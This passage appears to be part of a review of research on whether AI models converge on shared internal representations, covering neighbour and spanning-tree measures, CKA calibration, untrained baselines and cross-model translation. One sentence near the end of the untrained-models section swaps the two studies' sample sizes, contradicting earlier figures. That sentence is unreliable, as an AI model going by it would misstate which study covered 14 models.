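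They separated the two with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. In the earlier example of four photographs, network A's tree links the cat to the dog and the car to the truck, and joins the two pairs with one longer link. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. It covers the whole collection but does not account for the lengths of the links.

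All 204 vision–language pairs scored above chance on this measure, and scores generally rose with model size. Their rank correlation with mKNN scores was 0.968. You et al. concluded that models are converging on which items are related, both locally and globally.

They then required the distances to match too. After rescaling each model's distances, they gave a shared neighbour or link the weight

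exp(−|log(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Share of mKNN that remained | Share of tree overlap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as τ shrinks, so the falls in the table are expected. The flattening of the rise in alignment with model size as the test became stricter is more informative, and it occurred for both neighbours and trees. The two differed mainly in the strictest test, with τ = 0.0001, where 89.7% of pairs were still above chance for neighbours but only 40.2% for trees. A comparison of video and text models gave similar results.

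### Criteria of different strength

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies can disagree about the same models because they use criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The strongest is equal distances, followed by equal distances after rescaling and then the same order of distances. Criteria based on sets of nearest neighbours or on spanning trees are weaker than all three. Neither of these two kinds implies the other, so two models can have the same tree but different neighbours, or the reverse.

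Huh and colleagues' idealized contrastive learners would agree on all distances, the strongest criterion. But the paper's evidence from real models uses mKNN, one of the weaker criteria, so a high mKNN is compatible with the hypothesis but not strong evidence for it.

#### The scale of the test

Shi and colleagues measured how mKNN changes with the size of the test set, using captioned photographs and 15 pairs of vision and language models. With k fixed at 10, the median mKNN fell by a factor of about 11, from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the ratio of the median to chance rose from about 2 to 14.

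Each time the test set doubled, mKNN fell by about 33% for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. The vision–language scores were nearly the same for k = 10 and k = 100 when k was the same fraction of the test set.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse in Koepke and colleagues' test comes at least partly from comparing models at a finer scale. Their finding explains how the two studies of neighbours can both be right, but it does not weaken the conclusion that vision and language models differ in fine detail, because the Pythia pairs kept almost all of their overlap at the same scales.

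#### What the spanning trees add

A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the tree for the four photographs, two of the three links are nearest-neighbour links. In 136 vision–language pairs with 2,047 inputs, Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1, which probably explains much of the 0.968 correlation.

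The remaining links connect separate groups of neighbours, so they are better evidence about global structure. They matched more often than chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last layer. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improved with model size. These results support some global agreement between the models, but not yet global convergence.

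#### Calibration and the LLaMA-1 trend

The reanalysis also challenges the finding that global convergence disappears after calibration. The chance level of CKA is highest in layers whose representations vary in many directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold depends mostly on the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the best score. If that chance level rises faster than the best score as models grow, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one, as in the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.40.

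Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means CKA with every vision model rose with each increase in language-model size, and −1 means it always fell.

| Family | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
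| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained after calibration in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. The LLaMA-1 reversal is striking but rests on only three model sizes. Two of the six possible orderings of three values rise or fall steadily, so chance alone would produce such a pattern fairly often. The result is good evidence that calibration can reverse a trend, but not that larger LLaMA models become less like vision models.

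When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, instead of the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. However, their explanation is incomplete. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend became −0.88.

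The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before rescaling each representation to length 1. With the cap, the trends at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after subtracting the average score for shuffled pairs. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Even the trend in shared neighbours, which survived calibration in all four families, can depend on this seemingly minor choice.

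Vision and language models differ in the order of their distances as well as the size, so a difference in scale alone doesn't explain their low agreement. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealized model, two contrastive objectives produce distances with the same order but different scales. To check for this pattern in the pretrained models, they first allowed for shifting and rescaling the distances, then fitted the best increasing function from one model's distances to the other's. Fitting this function accounted for only about 0.1% of the mismatch or less.

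### Untrained models

Similarity between trained models is evidence of convergence only if training contributed to it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested this with 14 language models and 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.864 before training, when their weights were random, and 0.612 after. The overlap between nearest neighbours also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

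Untrained models have no knowledge of the world, so their similarity must come from their architectures and the text itself. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity is left over from shared architecture and data. The evidence doesn't establish the second conclusion, because a single score cannot distinguish leftover similarity from new similarity produced by training. Untrained models might represent two questions as similar because they contain the same words, while trained models might do so because the questions concern the same topic.

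*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a much smaller study, found a different pattern. It compared trained and untrained versions of one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, on a small set of words.

| Measure, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| mKNN | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

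CKA was again higher for the untrained models, but mKNN was three to six times as high for the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few units with extremely large values, which dominate the similarity matrix but have less effect on the ranking of neighbours.

This explanation cannot account for the neighbour overlap that Usama and Chang measured, which was also higher in untrained models. To get one vector per input, Usama and Chang used the last token, while Cárdenas Piepereit averaged over tokens and, in most of the models, left out the first token because its values dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit's study deserves more weight because it covered 14 models, while Usama and Chang compared only one pair. But whether training makes language models share more neighbours may depend on how the vectors are obtained.

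Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more similar on questions that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Outside mathematics, at least, this fits poorly with the idea that models become alike by representing the world accurately. Usama and Chang suggest that models' attention is more diffuse on hard questions, which would make their representations less distinctive, but the evidence for this explanation is a correlation.

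### Shared information and its effect on answers

Two models can contain the same information without using it in the same way, or at all. Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier to predict, from one model's representation of a question, whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied the same classifier to other models, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared a little information about how likely they were to be right.

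To find out whether this information affected the answers, they removed the directions the classifier relied on. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test on questions that at least ten of the 14 models could answer. The shared information about correctness therefore had little causal effect. But the experiment removed only one kind of information, and only the part a linear classifier could use. A signal that predicts whether an answer will be right does not have to help produce that answer, so the result does not show that shared representations in general have little effect.

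The models were also less similar in later layers. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before the classifier first did better than chance and 0.274 in the layers after that. Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that the models encode a question similarly but work out the answer differently.

Cárdenas Piepereit tested causal effects more directly, by translating one model's representation into another's and inserting it while the second model generated text. For three pairs of models, the translation identified the right question among 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. But inserting it had a measurable effect only from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and not in the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target. With Phi-3-mini, the output resembled the source question more than the 19 others in 7 of 30 trials, and never when the inserted representation came from another question. This effect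 was barely statistically significant. Apparently, a good match between representations is not enough to make them interchangeable.

### Models of matter and translation between embeddings

Evidence for convergence also comes from scientific models. *Universally converging representations of matter across scientific foundation models* (Edamadaka and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly sixty of them, including interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a collection of atoms. According to Shi and colleagues, the representations of these potentials became more similar to those of the best-performing model as their energy errors fell.

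This resembles the trend in vision and language models and has a similar weakness, because the scores are not calibrated. Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in crystals, even for some kinds of model that Edamadaka and colleagues had found strongly aligned. Edamadaka and colleagues had averaged the representations over each structure, and averages can match when the representations of single atoms do not, just as 0 and 2 have the same average as 1 and 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the data also differed, so a fair test would apply both criteria to the same structures.

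Jha and colleagues (2025) provided a different kind of evidence by translating text embeddings from one model to another without any paired examples. The method, as Koepke and colleagues note, uses cycle consistency, which means that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original. Many wrong translations would pass this test, so the method must also rely on the overall shapes of the two clouds of embeddings.

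Translation without paired examples is evidence of shared geometry because it should work only if the models' representations form clouds of points with similar and distinctive shapes. If an irregular cloud is copied and the copy is rotated, the shape alone determines which point corresponds to which. The corners of two squares would match in eight different ways, and two clouds with unrelated shapes would not match at all.

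This is stronger evidence for convergence than a modest overlap between neighbours, but the models all process text. It fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that pairs of language models remain well aligned in large collections. They add that attempts to match images with text without paired examples have worked only in restricted settings, such as small sets of image classes.

### Why public models are not independent

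Public models are trained separately, but they are not a clean test of convergence because they share much of their data and design as well as the world they describe.

Language models learn largely from internet text, and the main test of alignment uses captions from Wikipedia. CLIP learns from captions, and ImageNet models learn from categories that people named. OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA, so these two families are similar by design. Koepke and colleagues think agreement about broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) as evidence that overlap in data and tasks makes representations similar.

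Calibration does not solve this problem. Shuffling the captions removes every connection between an image and its text, whether the models learned it from a common source or from separate observations of the world. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that the agreement is not due to chance, but it does not show where the agreement comes from.

Shared architecture also complicates the disputed comparisons, because all 17 vision models and all the language models are transformers. The high similarity of untrained models shows how much architecture can affect some measures. In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of four language models from different developers, the three that process text in one direction had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with each other. Their CKA with FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, was at most 0.11. By this measure, architecture mattered more than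 who had trained the model or on what data. The mKNN scores for the two sets of pairs overlapped, however, so the evidence is inconclusive.

The number of comparisons can also overstate the evidence, because the 204 pairs come from only 29 models and a peculiarity of one language model affects 17 pairs. Within a family, larger models are usually also deeper and wider. Shi and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to tell whether size, depth or width is responsible for a trend in the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA models.

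Small experiments can avoid these problems by varying one factor at a time, as Bansal and colleagues did when they stitched together networks that shared no training images. Doing the same for large models would require training several on separate data and with different architectures, then comparing them on material none had seen.
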